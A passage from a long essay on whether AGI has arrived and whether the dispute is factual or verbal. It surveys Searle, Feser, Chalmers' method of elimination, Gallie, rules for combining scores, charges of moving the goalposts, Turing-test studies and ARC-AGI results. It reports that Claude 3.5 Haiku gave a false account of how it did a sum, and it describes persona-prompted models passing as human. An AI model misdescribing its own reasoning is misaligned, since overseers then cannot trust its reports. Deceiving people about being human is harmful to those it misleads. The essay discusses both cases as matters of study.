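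The comparison works for magic because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether physical symbol processing can be thought. Brain cells also respond to the physical and chemical properties of their inputs, so if that rules out understanding in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain. Feser avoids this conclusion because he doesn't think the human intellect is wholly physical. Searle avoided it by holding that brains have biological powers that programs lack. Either premise might be true, but someone who rejects both has little reason to accept that a computer can only imitate thought.

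Simulating a process sometimes amounts to performing it. A program that simulates addition really does add, although one that simulates a storm produces no rain. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning is like addition in this respect, because reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from what they have just written. On this view, their reasoning is human-level without being human-like. The argument is plausible for reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether the models understand what they are reasoning about.

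### One black box or two

Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature in April 2026. His objection doesn't depend on any theory of the intellect. He accuses Chen and colleagues of treating people and language models as black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. He says we have to explain people's behaviour by intelligence, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. But engineers built language models, and they know that the models work by statistically optimised prediction of the next token, a word or piece of a word. Vannacci thinks this explains what a model does without any appeal to understanding.

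*Intelligenza umana e LLM*, his longer version in Italian, adds that a system can be too complicated to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) are harsher in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, calling it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They argue that people designed the networks' structure and know their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate.

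Vannacci says that establishing AGI would take evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. He doesn't say that AGI is impossible, but no computer program could ever provide that evidence, because everything it does follows from its code, its stored numbers and its inputs. His rule also implies, oddly, that if neuroscientists one day explained completely how brains produce speech, we would lose our reason for calling one another intelligent. He could reply that people qualify whatever neuroscience discovers, because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but that would leave us without a rule for octopuses or aliens.

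### What the training objective leaves open

The more serious problem is that engineers can know what they trained a network to do without knowing how it does it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Guest and colleagues are right that engineers know the task and the parts. But training produces the procedure without anyone writing it down.

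A network can get better at predicting what follows "36 + 59 =" by memorising sums or by learning to add, and the training objective rewards both. Somebody has to look inside the network to find out which it has done. Researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They found one pathway that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method that schools teach.

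The same researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the right answer alone, because it shows that the model used an intermediate fact and was not just repeating a memorised sentence.

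These findings weaken Vannacci's argument considerably. A model predicts the next token whether it looks up an answer or works it out, so next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation. The findings don't show that language models in general are intelligent, though. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model they studied is now old. The model's false account of how it did the addition also shows that inferring how a model thinks from what it writes is risky. A commenter at Leiter Reports who has reviewed this kind of research thinks it makes the claim that models merely interpolate between training examples look strained, but cites evidence both for and against the idea that they hold systematic models of the world.

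Feser could accept all of this and still say the activity for Texas is just more syntax. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) puts a similar worry more plainly. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a real fire, while a model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire". The California experiment shows how one internal representation affects another, but not what connects either of them to an actual state.

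### Replies from people who trust behaviour

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that AI systems merely make statistical predictions by saying that all intelligence has to extract structure from correlations. That seems right, so learning from statistics can't by itself disqualify a system. But children also learn by acting on things, such as pushing a cup off a table to see what happens, so the comparison with human learning isn't exact.

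On embodiment, they point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who Johnson reports dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. The alien is the better example because Hawking had a body and had learned about the world with it, as Will Conner objected at Daily Nous. Conner added that critics who require a body usually care whether a system can adapt to feedback from its surroundings, which a conversation by radio might provide.

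The Comment's reply about understanding is weaker. It says that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. When asked what would happen if a dropped wine glass were made of rubber, a language model will say that it would probably bounce. But Searle's man could give the same answer in Chinese without knowing that the question was about a glass. Ali Hasan pointed out this conflict in the Daily Nous discussion and said that the Comment doesn't address it.

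Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would tell Searle, as they would any prescriptive critic, to devise a better test. A better test doesn't help against Block's machine, because its programmers have already written down a good answer to anything the judge could type in the time allowed. Block's example is an argument against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's assumption that passing a good enough test is sufficient for intelligence.

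In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro makes a different objection, arguing that people have long dismissed inconvenient minds by conceding the performance and calling it imitation. He cites the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley, who had been enslaved, as well as research on animals. In one experiment, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a reward. When left alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the demonstrator move one further away. A behavioural test was enough to show that they hadn't simply copied what they saw.

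Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what measurable result would change their minds, and to choose one that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Maudlin could probably meet this demand if the result could include facts about how a system works. Feser probably couldn't, because he thinks no program could be intelligent. He could still be right, since his claim is conceptual and no experiment can refute it. The same is true of the claim that good performance is sufficient for intelligence. But Feser has to persuade people that his concept of intelligence is the right one, and can't present his view as the cautious reading of the evidence.

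### What a test-based ruling assumes

Block's machine shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. Neither it nor any of the other arguments shows that present models lack intelligence without a disputed premise about brains or minds. A body that had to rule on AGI would have to take a side on whether behaviour can establish intelligence, because its choice of method would commit it to an answer.

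Suppose a panel announces that a system will count as generally intelligent if it matches skilled adults on 95 per cent of 1,000 tasks. A system passes, and nobody finds a fault in the tests. Feser can accept every score and still reject the ruling, because he disputes the panel's decision to treat performance as sufficient for intelligence. Harder tasks wouldn't resolve that disagreement, and neither would giving him a seat on the panel if it still decided by scores. If the system failed, he would agree that it wasn't intelligent, but he already believed that before the test.

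The panel might win over someone like Maudlin by also hiring researchers to examine how the system reached its answers. The developer would have to give them access to the model's internals, and the parties would have to agree beforehand on which internal processes were enough like human thought. Feser would still object to the panel calling the system generally intelligent, but he could accept a finding that it meets the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, since a machine could do that without being intelligent in his sense.

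## Whether the dispute is about facts or about a word

Chen and colleagues think that current models have reached general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 a little over halfway there, but both assume that there is a real threshold to reach. Several other writers deny this. They think nobody could find out whether AGI has arrived, because no natural line separates AGI from other systems.

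### The view that there is no threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this view in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, soon after Cowen declared o3 to be AGI. They thought that if AGI were as momentous as people supposed, it ought to be obvious when someone had built it. Sceptics usually answered declarations like Cowen's by pointing out that nobody agrees on a definition, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought missed the point.

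In "AGI is not a milestone", Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because anyone could see whether the bomb exploded, and because its use changed the war and world politics almost at once. They argue that AGI will have no such milestone because no level of ability stands out from the levels just below it. They also expect its effects to come slowly, since firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, as they did over decades with electricity. On this view, a company's declaration that it has achieved AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

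Narayanan and Kapoor also find a fault in each of three kinds of definition. The charter's definition concerns AI's impact on work, which they think matters most, but impact depends partly on how people use a system. However capable an AI is, it can't outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions concern what goes on inside a system, which is hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores are easy to apply, but developers can train for the tests without making anything useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could tell only in retrospect whether a system had been AGI.

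They overstate their objection to the charter's definition a little when they call it a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. A drug's benefits also depend on what doctors and patients do with it, but researchers still learn a lot from trials before it goes on sale. A year-long trial of an AI system at 40 firms would be expensive and imperfect, but it wouldn't take decades.

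OpenAI's launch of Astra fits their claim about consequences fairly well. The finding that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking came with extra safety tests and restricted access, while Brockman's remark about AGI did not trigger any contract terms.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with the harm that talk of AGI does to science. They describe an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers believe they share a goal because they use the same word. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it handles, and its success with data unlike what it trained on. Someone who claims progress towards generality without choosing a meaning can cite almost any result in support, and no result counts against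 the claim.

They also argue that a definition can look technical while expressing a value judgment. A standard based on economic value, for example, ranks paid work above everything else that intelligence is good for. They don't define AGI themselves, because the dispute over its meaning is one of their main subjects. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

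The blog post *Turing cycles* finds fault with the question that Chen and colleagues ask. The history of intelligence testing shows how easily people treat intelligence as one thing, but "human-level intelligence" covers a tangle of related abilities. On this view, the answer would be that AI has human-level intelligence in one sense and lacks it in another.

Goertzel evidently thinks there is still something to judge, even though he calls the human level arbitrary, because he told Musser in the same article that Astra lacked a creative spark. Once people agree on an arbitrary line, whether something has crossed it is a question of fact. The voting age is arbitrary, since nobody's judgement changes suddenly at 18, but whether a voter has turned 18 is a fact. People haven't agreed on a line for AGI, and Musser thinks that anyone who draws a precise one now has simply decided that "enough is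 enough".

### Banning the word

People who haven't agreed on what counts as artificial general intelligence may be arguing only about a word. The philosopher David Chalmers explains how to check in *Verbal Disputes*, beginning with a case from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved have no facts left to discover about the case.

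In a verbal dispute of this kind, people seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what a word means. Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and not just because of some other word. The disagreement has to be part of the original one, so that settling it would help to settle the original.
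3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts or values. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

Two astronomers arguing over whether Pluto is a planet might have nothing left to disagree about if they stopped using the word "planet", but lawyers in a murder trial would still disagree about whether the defendant stabbed the victim, even if they couldn't say "murderer".

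The 2023 exchange between Agüera y Arcas and Norvig on one side and Marcus and Davis on the other is a good test case, because both pairs were writing about the same models in the same month. Without the terms "AGI" and "general intelligence", much of their argument disappears. All four accepted that the models did many tasks nobody had specifically trained them for, but also that they made things up, got simple sums wrong and could score well on an exam without being able to do the job it tests for. They all expected later systems to be better.

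Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own subscript. AGI₁ could mean a system that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, often with some success, and AGI₂ one that also does them reliably. Marcus's criteria, which he drew up after consulting Goertzel and Legg, included reliability. Both pairs could agree that ChatGPT was AGI₁ but not AGI₂. They would then have no reason to argue about which one should be called AGI, unless something depended on the name.

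Three disagreements survive the ban, though.

The first concerns how well the models worked. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models could competently do nearly any measurable information task that people can do in words. Marcus and Davis called this "just obviously not so", and listed ordinary language tasks such as writing factual prose, summarising and checking whether a claim is true. Some of this disagreement goes away if "competently" is banned too, since nobody disputed that Marcus's nine-year-old could multiply five-digit numbers better than a language model. But the two pairs also seem to have expected different answers to the factual question of how often a model's summary of a report contains something invented.

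They also disagreed about novel tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that a model could take on anything a user could describe. Marcus and Davis replied that the models' exam results were hard to interpret without knowing how many law exams GPT-4 had seen in training. Testers could investigate this without agreeing on what "AGI" means. They could invent several hundred small tasks, some slight variations on common puzzles and others unlike anything in print. If a model's success rate fell sharply as the tasks became less familiar, that would support Marcus and Davis, while a slight drop would support Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.

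Finally, they disagreed about whether the remaining gaps would close. Marcus and Davis thought AGI was probably "at least a few paradigm shifts away", and that it might require systems to maintain detailed models of the world over time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated the flaws as more like ENIAC's slowness, which engineers overcame by improving the same basic kind of machine. Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* quotes Norvig as saying that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", just as powered flight arrived at Kitty Hawk in 1903.

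That comparison depends on a forecast. People honour the Wright brothers' aeroplane partly because later aeroplanes developed from it. If practical flight had needed a completely different machine, theirs might now be a curiosity. Similarly, people are likely to remember the 2023 models as the first AGI only if later, better systems descend from them. So for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, whether the gaps will close is part of the original dispute. It matters less to Marcus and Davis, who could have granted that some future language model would be AGI and still denied that ChatGPT was.

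Several of the gaps have closed since 2023, partly through access to tools and training on intermediate reasoning steps. If Marcus called those additions paradigm shifts and Norvig called them refinements, they would have a new verbal dispute and would need to stop using "paradigm shift" as well.

The exchange was therefore partly verbal and partly factual. The test could give a different result for another pair of opponents, because Chalmers applies it to particular people and what they already agree on. Feser and Chen could give up the word "intelligence" and still disagree about whether a model grasps concepts. If they also had to give up "grasp", "concept" and "understand", they might not be able to state their disagreement. Chalmers allows that some ideas are so basic that a language has no other words for them, and that being unable to restate a dispute about such ideas doesn't show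 that it was verbal.

### Why people keep arguing about the word

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) points out that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. People could have ended the verbal part of the AGI dispute in 2023 by saying "broad but unreliable" and moving on. They didn't, and *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) offers an explanation. People who use a word differently may be disagreeing about how they ought to use it, which the paper calls a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers rarely say that they are discussing a word. Each recommends a use to the other by using the word that way.

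For example, two officials may agree about exactly what an interrogator did to a prisoner and for how long, but disagree about whether it was torture. People condemn what they call torture, and the law forbids it, so the officials are arguing about whether this treatment should be condemned in the same way. They aren't confused, and splitting the word into two senses, "torture₁" and "torture₂", wouldn't help them much.

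Use of the word "AGI" has also had practical consequences. According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, the original deal between OpenAI and Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, until the companies removed that clause in April 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI companies' share prices may rest partly on promises of AGI, and that a company seen as the leader attracts customers and staff more easily. A company could also claim credit for building the first AGI. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg on X whether he accepted the Noema essay's argument, they took his reply to mean that the essay had lowered the bar, which is a complaint about the standard for AGI rather than about what ChatGPT can do.

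In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett count arguments about how to make a vague term precise as negotiations over a word, along with choices between two separate concepts. "Most economically valuable work" could mean 51 per cent of it or 95 per cent, and someone who insists on 95 is proposing a rule for how to use the phrase.

*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* objects that this explanation makes competent speakers strangely unaware of what they are saying, and argues that people can negotiate in this way only if they know that they mean different things. That is a serious problem for a general theory of language, but less of one here, because people arguing about AGI usually know that they mean different things by it. The Noema essay opens by acknowledging that AGI means many different things to different people, and Brockman said much the same at Sequoia's conference.

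Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This objection applies to AGI. Two regulators could agree to call Astra AGI and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released it. They could also agree that it was too dangerous to release without discussing what to call it.

A negotiation over what "AGI" means can still go well or badly, because some definitions serve a given purpose better than others. A single definition is unlikely to suit every purpose. Lawyers writing a contract need a standard that an auditor can check. A labour ministry preparing for job losses needs to know what the system costs and how often someone has to correct it. A scientist who studies learning may care only about how many attempts the system needs to master a new game.

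### Whether AGI is an essentially contested concept

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie examined disputes that don't end even when everyone argues in good faith. He began with an ordinary dispute, over whether an artist painted a picture in oils or in tempera. People can normally settle this by examining the paint, because they agree on what makes a picture an oil painting. Examining the paint won't help them settle whether the picture is art.

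A concept like "art" isn't just vague at the edges. As the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept* explains, people disagree about the core of the concept as well as about borderline cases. Gallie gave seven conditions for such concepts, and AGI meets most of them:

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Yes, even for people who fear the achievement |
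| The achievement has several parts | Yes: breadth, reliability, learning and others |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes: Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first |
| The standard can change as circumstances change | Yes: many definitions have dropped physical skills |
| Each side knows that others contest its use | Yes |
| All sides look back to a shared example | Doubtful |
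| Continued argument helps to preserve or improve the achievement | Doubtful |

Humans are the obvious candidate for the shared example, and Chen and colleagues treat them that way. But Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason much better than people do, and Chollet's standard is a way of learning, whoever or whatever does it. There is also no machine that everyone accepts as the original AGI.

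It's also unclear whether the dispute improves anything. Other scholars have called privacy an essentially contested concept, and on that view disagreement about it is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this example but are less positive about AGI, and argue that vague goals make bad science worse. But the dispute over AGI prompted Chollet to design his benchmarks and Hendrycks and colleagues to write a detailed standard, and both have taught people something about the models.

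AGI therefore resembles Gallie's concepts without clearly being one of them. The resemblance is close enough to explain why new test results haven't ended the dispute. But people who need a definition for a limited purpose can still agree on one, so the resemblance doesn't show that the dispute can't end.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

Even people who agree on which abilities matter have to decide how to combine them. Suppose testers divide intelligence into ten domains and measure the share of tasks in each that a system does as well as a skilled adult. The system scores 90 per cent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, long-term memory. Its mean score is 81 per cent and its minimum is 0. If the pass mark in each domain is 50 per cent, it passes nine of the ten.

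System B scores 70 per cent in every domain. Which is closer to AGI?

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81% | 70% | A |
| Minimum | 0% | 70% | B |
| Domains passed at 50% | 9 | 10 | B |
| Domains passed at 80% | 9 | 0 | A |

Choosing a rule means deciding what matters. Taking the mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable if the system works in an office where someone else can remember things for it. Taking the minimum rates the system by its worst ability, which makes sense if it has to work alone and every task needs all ten abilities. Counting passes ignores how far a system falls short in any one domain. This resembles Morris and colleagues' description of AGI as at least as capable as a human "at most tasks".

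The mean also depends on each domain's weight. If memory makes up a fraction w of the total and the other nine domains share the rest, System A's score is 90 × (1 − w), which is higher than System B's 70 only if w is less than 2/9, or about 22 per cent. A judge who thinks memory is worth a quarter of general intelligence will therefore put B ahead, while one who thinks it is worth a tenth will put A ahead.

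Even the number of domains can affect the ranking. If the testers merged the nine strong domains into three and kept memory separate, A's mean would fall from 81 to 67.5 per cent, below B's, with no change in A's answers.

More testing wouldn't resolve this, because the rules would rank the two systems differently even if the scores were certain. Data can help once people have chosen a purpose. For example, an employer who wants to replace bookkeepers can measure how often bookkeepers rely on long-term memory and set its weight accordingly. But those measurements can't show that the definition of "AGI" should be based on replacing bookkeepers.

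Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring a score of 100 out of 100. A system can reach that total only with full marks in every domain, so the mean and the minimum are both 100 however the domains are weighted. Below 100, the mean can differ from the minimum and change with the weights, so GPT-5's total of 57 depends on the decision to weight all ten domains equally.

### Clear cases

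People who believe that AGI is a real category can accept almost all of this. Chen and colleagues don't set an exact threshold because "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries" (quoted in Daily Nous). For example, some men are bald and others aren't, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald.

The reply works against the argument that, because there is no sharp line, no system could ever be AGI. Suppose a System C scores 99 per cent in all ten domains. Its mean and minimum are both 99 however the domains are weighted, and it passes every domain at any pass mark up to 99. The choice of rule hardly matters for System C, though it matters a great deal for System A. If C could also learn new work as quickly as a person and do most paid jobs without supervision, it would satisfy nearly every definition in use.

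It's harder to argue that a current system is already a clear case, because people who know the facts usually agree about clear cases. Chen and colleagues have concluded that current models have general intelligence, but Mollick, who tests new models closely and is often impressed by them, would only say "almost". Astra also got a near-perfect score on extremely difficult mathematics but less than half marks on office procedures. Those results don't compare it with people, but the rules are likely to give different answers for a system with scores this uneven.

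Narayanan and Kapoor could grant that System C was AGI and still deny that its arrival was a milestone. They distinguish a system's capability (the tasks it can do correctly) from its power (what people allow it to change in the world). System C would affect very little if it stayed in a laboratory with no internet connection, while a much weaker system could do serious damage if a bank let it move money without supervision.

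## The charge of moving the goalposts

There is no agreed standard for AGI, so the standard is easy to change. Many people who think AGI has arrived accuse their critics of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a standard after a machine has met it in order to avoid conceding the point.

The complaint is much older than language models. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, observed that people stop treating a problem as a sign of intelligence once a machine has solved it. This pattern is now called the AI effect, and its best-known wording comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." If people use the word that way, no machine can ever be intelligent, because each task stops counting once a machine can do it. A sceptic who follows Tesler's rule would reject any machine, whatever it could do, so his scepticism is not evidence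 about a particular one.

For decades, chess was a standard example of a game that requires thought, until Deep Blue won and people said that it had only searched. People have since responded in roughly the same way to machines' success at conversation, law exams and olympiad mathematics. In their Nature Comment, Chen and colleagues complain about a hypothesis that is narrowed after each success. For example, a critic might say that language models only recombine their training text and so will never solve a new problem. When a model solves one, he says that it will never solve a harder one, and he is no less confident in his theory even though his first prediction was wrong.

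The Turing test best supports the charge of moving the goalposts, because it dates from 1950 and no AI company devised it. *Turing cycles* notes that the Comment starts from Turing's paper and argues that current AI would have satisfied Turing.

### The machine that people took for a person

In the usual version of Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass for human, and then says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first robust evidence that a machine had passed it. (Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Comment.)

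The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each judge chatted with both partners at once for up to five minutes, side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which typically lasted eight messages.

Researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop. They had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the one that worked best. With this persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 56 per cent of the time. When the models were instructed only to convince the judge that they were human, the figures fell to 36 and 38 per cent.

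Judges who guessed at random would take any machine for the human 50 per cent of the time, so the experiment also needed a machine that ought to fail. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges took it for the human 23 per cent of the time, so they could usually tell a person from a bad imitation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model tested without a persona, did no better, at 21 per cent.

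A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 73, meaning that judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. This partly reflects what the judges were looking for. They mostly made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of the real person, and GPT-4.5 had few chances to show too much knowledge while playing a teenager who typed four words at a time.

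Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and intelligence only indirectly. But they defend the use of a persona, arguing that a model that can take on a character when asked is more capable than one that can't. In this design, the model also had to seem more human than a real person, which is harder than seeming plausible.

Marcus and his co-authors Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro criticised the Comment for relying on the Turing test, but didn't discuss this experiment. They consider the test easy to game, and cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. ELIZA's result partly answers this objection, because the judges in this experiment weren't fooled by every chatbot, but it doesn't resolve the concern about using amateurs. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest longer tests, expert judges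 and rewards for right answers.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a test in which each judge talked to one partner, either a person or a machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and identified real people as human 67 per cent of the time, and the researchers counted that as a pass. They then made the test harder by giving each judge two partners to compare. They were plainly not trying to avoid conceding a pass, since they went on to report that GPT-4.5 had passed the harder test too.

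### When changing a standard is a fault

Researchers replace tests all the time. Replacing a standard for AGI deserves blame if all of the following are true:

- The same person held the old standard and now holds the new one.
- That person treated the old standard as sufficient for AGI, and not just as a sign of progress.
- A system met it in the way the person intended, without using a loophole.
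- The person's only reason for the change is that the system met it.

People who cite chess as a case of moved goalposts usually don't name anyone who moved them. Many people may have thought that chess took intelligence without any particular critic having promised to call a chess champion generally intelligent. Even a critic who made that promise and took it back after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 might have learned something from the match. Until then, everyone who played chess at that level could also hold a conversation and cook a meal. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play at that level and do nothing else, which is a reason to think that chess was a poor test.

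On the Turing test, the charge does not apply to some prominent critics. Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980 and Block his list-of-conversations argument in 1981, decades before GPT-4.5. Their standard may be mistaken, but it has not changed. To show that Marcus moved the goalposts, an accuser would have to find a passage in which he accepted the test as sufficient. The charge would be fair against someone who accepted the test until 2025 and then dropped it, arguing only that it had obviously been a bad test.

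It is harder to judge whether Marcus has moved the goalposts on his other challenges. Some of the failures that he and Davis listed in 2023 have disappeared, and he still denies that AGI has arrived. *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, a debate on the psychologist Steven Pinker's website, contains a defence of their earlier challenges to the language model GPT-3. According to this defence, the challenges tested the scientific hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and Marcus and Davis's case did not have to depend on the results.

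That seems fair, but if failing a task is evidence against a system, then passing it must be at least slight evidence in its favour. A critic who emphasised bad multiplication in 2023 and now dismisses good multiplication has broken no promise, but he is counting only the evidence against the system. Chen and colleagues are right to complain about that, whether or not anyone ever named a sufficient standard. Marcus did better by putting his name to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, under which GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics.

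### Several critics who look like one

Three hypothetical critics have different standards for AGI. Ana requires a machine that can pass for a person in conversation, Ben requires one that can win at the mathematics olympiad, and Chloe requires one that can do a month of office work unsupervised. When a model passes for a person, Ana concedes and moves on to other subjects. Journalists still want a sceptic to quote, so they turn to Ben. A year later a model wins at the olympiad, Ben concedes too, and the journalists turn to Chloe.

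If one critic demands conversation, another mathematics and a third office work, headlines that attribute all three demands to "the critics" can make them look like a retreat, even though no critic has changed position. Real critics differ at least as much as these do. Block cares how a machine produces its answers, Bach cares how much data it needed, and Wozniak's coffee test requires a body, so no written exam could have satisfied all of them.

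The accusers could reply that there will always be another Chloe, so "the critics" as a group will never be satisfied. That may well be true, but the group never agreed on a standard that it could later change. To support the charge, the accusers need dated statements from one person.

### What a pass is worth after training for the test

Even someone who did treat a test as sufficient can have a good reason to drop it. A teacher can learn a good deal about her pupils' vocabulary from a quiz on 50 words, until they get hold of the list. After that, the same quiz produces higher scores but no longer measures vocabulary. Psychologists would say it has lost its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.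 With language models, test questions can also leak into the training data, a problem called contamination that worried Bubeck's team.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are generally intelligent, and a generally intelligent system passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time. At first only 5 per cent of the other systems pass, but after developers start training for the test, 60 per cent do.

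| | General systems that pass (of 20) | Other systems that pass (of 80) | Chance that a system that passes is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before developers train for the test | 18 | 4 | 18/22, about 82% |
| Afterwards | 18 | 48 | 18/66, about 27% |

In Bayes' formula, the same calculation with a prior probability of 20 per cent is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82 before, and 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27 after. A critic is therefore not cheating if she says one year that a pass would nearly convince her and the next year that it wouldn't.

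The example also limits how far she can dismiss a pass. Even after the training, a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 20 to 27 per cent. If a system passed before anyone trained for the test, its probability of being general is still 82 per cent, and she can't discount that in hindsight. She may reasonably give more weight to a failure, since even after the training only 2 of the 34 systems that fail are general, or about 6 per cent. She may also ask for a fresh test. But if the fresh test is as good as the old one used to be, and its results don't otherwise depend on the old one's, she has to accept that a system that passes both has about an 87 per cent chance of being general.

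Her 60 per cent is justified only if she has some evidence that developers trained for the test, other than a machine having passed it. Without that evidence, she is applying Tesler's rule again.

### ARC-AGI from o3 to Astra

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-documented case of a test that keeps changing. Each task in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. That December, Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7 per cent within the cost limit, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power.

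He called this a genuine breakthrough. In the same post he wrote that he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks, and that a harder version of the test was coming within months. Someone who claims that skeptics move the goalposts could cite this post as a strong example.

The charge is weaker against ARC Prize, which had said repeatedly in 2024 that passing its test would not amount to AGI. Version 2 of the test was not a response to o3 either, since work on it had begun in late 2021, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). There were also doubts about how o3 had passed. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training tasks, and its costlier run came to about $4,560 a task, for puzzles that people would do for about $5.

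The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored between 41 and 53 per cent on version 1 of ARC-AGI and under 3 per cent on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on the tasks. But it was also a different model from the earlier o3 and used less computing power, so its lower score doesn't show how much the training had helped the earlier one.

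*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one revealed. The launch score for version 3 below comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scores for GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Version | Released | What a system has to do | Early score | Later scores |
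|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-4o: 5% | o3 preview: 75.7% or 87.5% (December 2024); GPT-5.6: over 90% (July 2026) |
| 2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules at once | o3: under 3% | GPT-5.6: over 90% (July 2026) |
| 3 | March 2026 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | Best model: 0.37% | GPT-5.6: 7.8% (July 2026); Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

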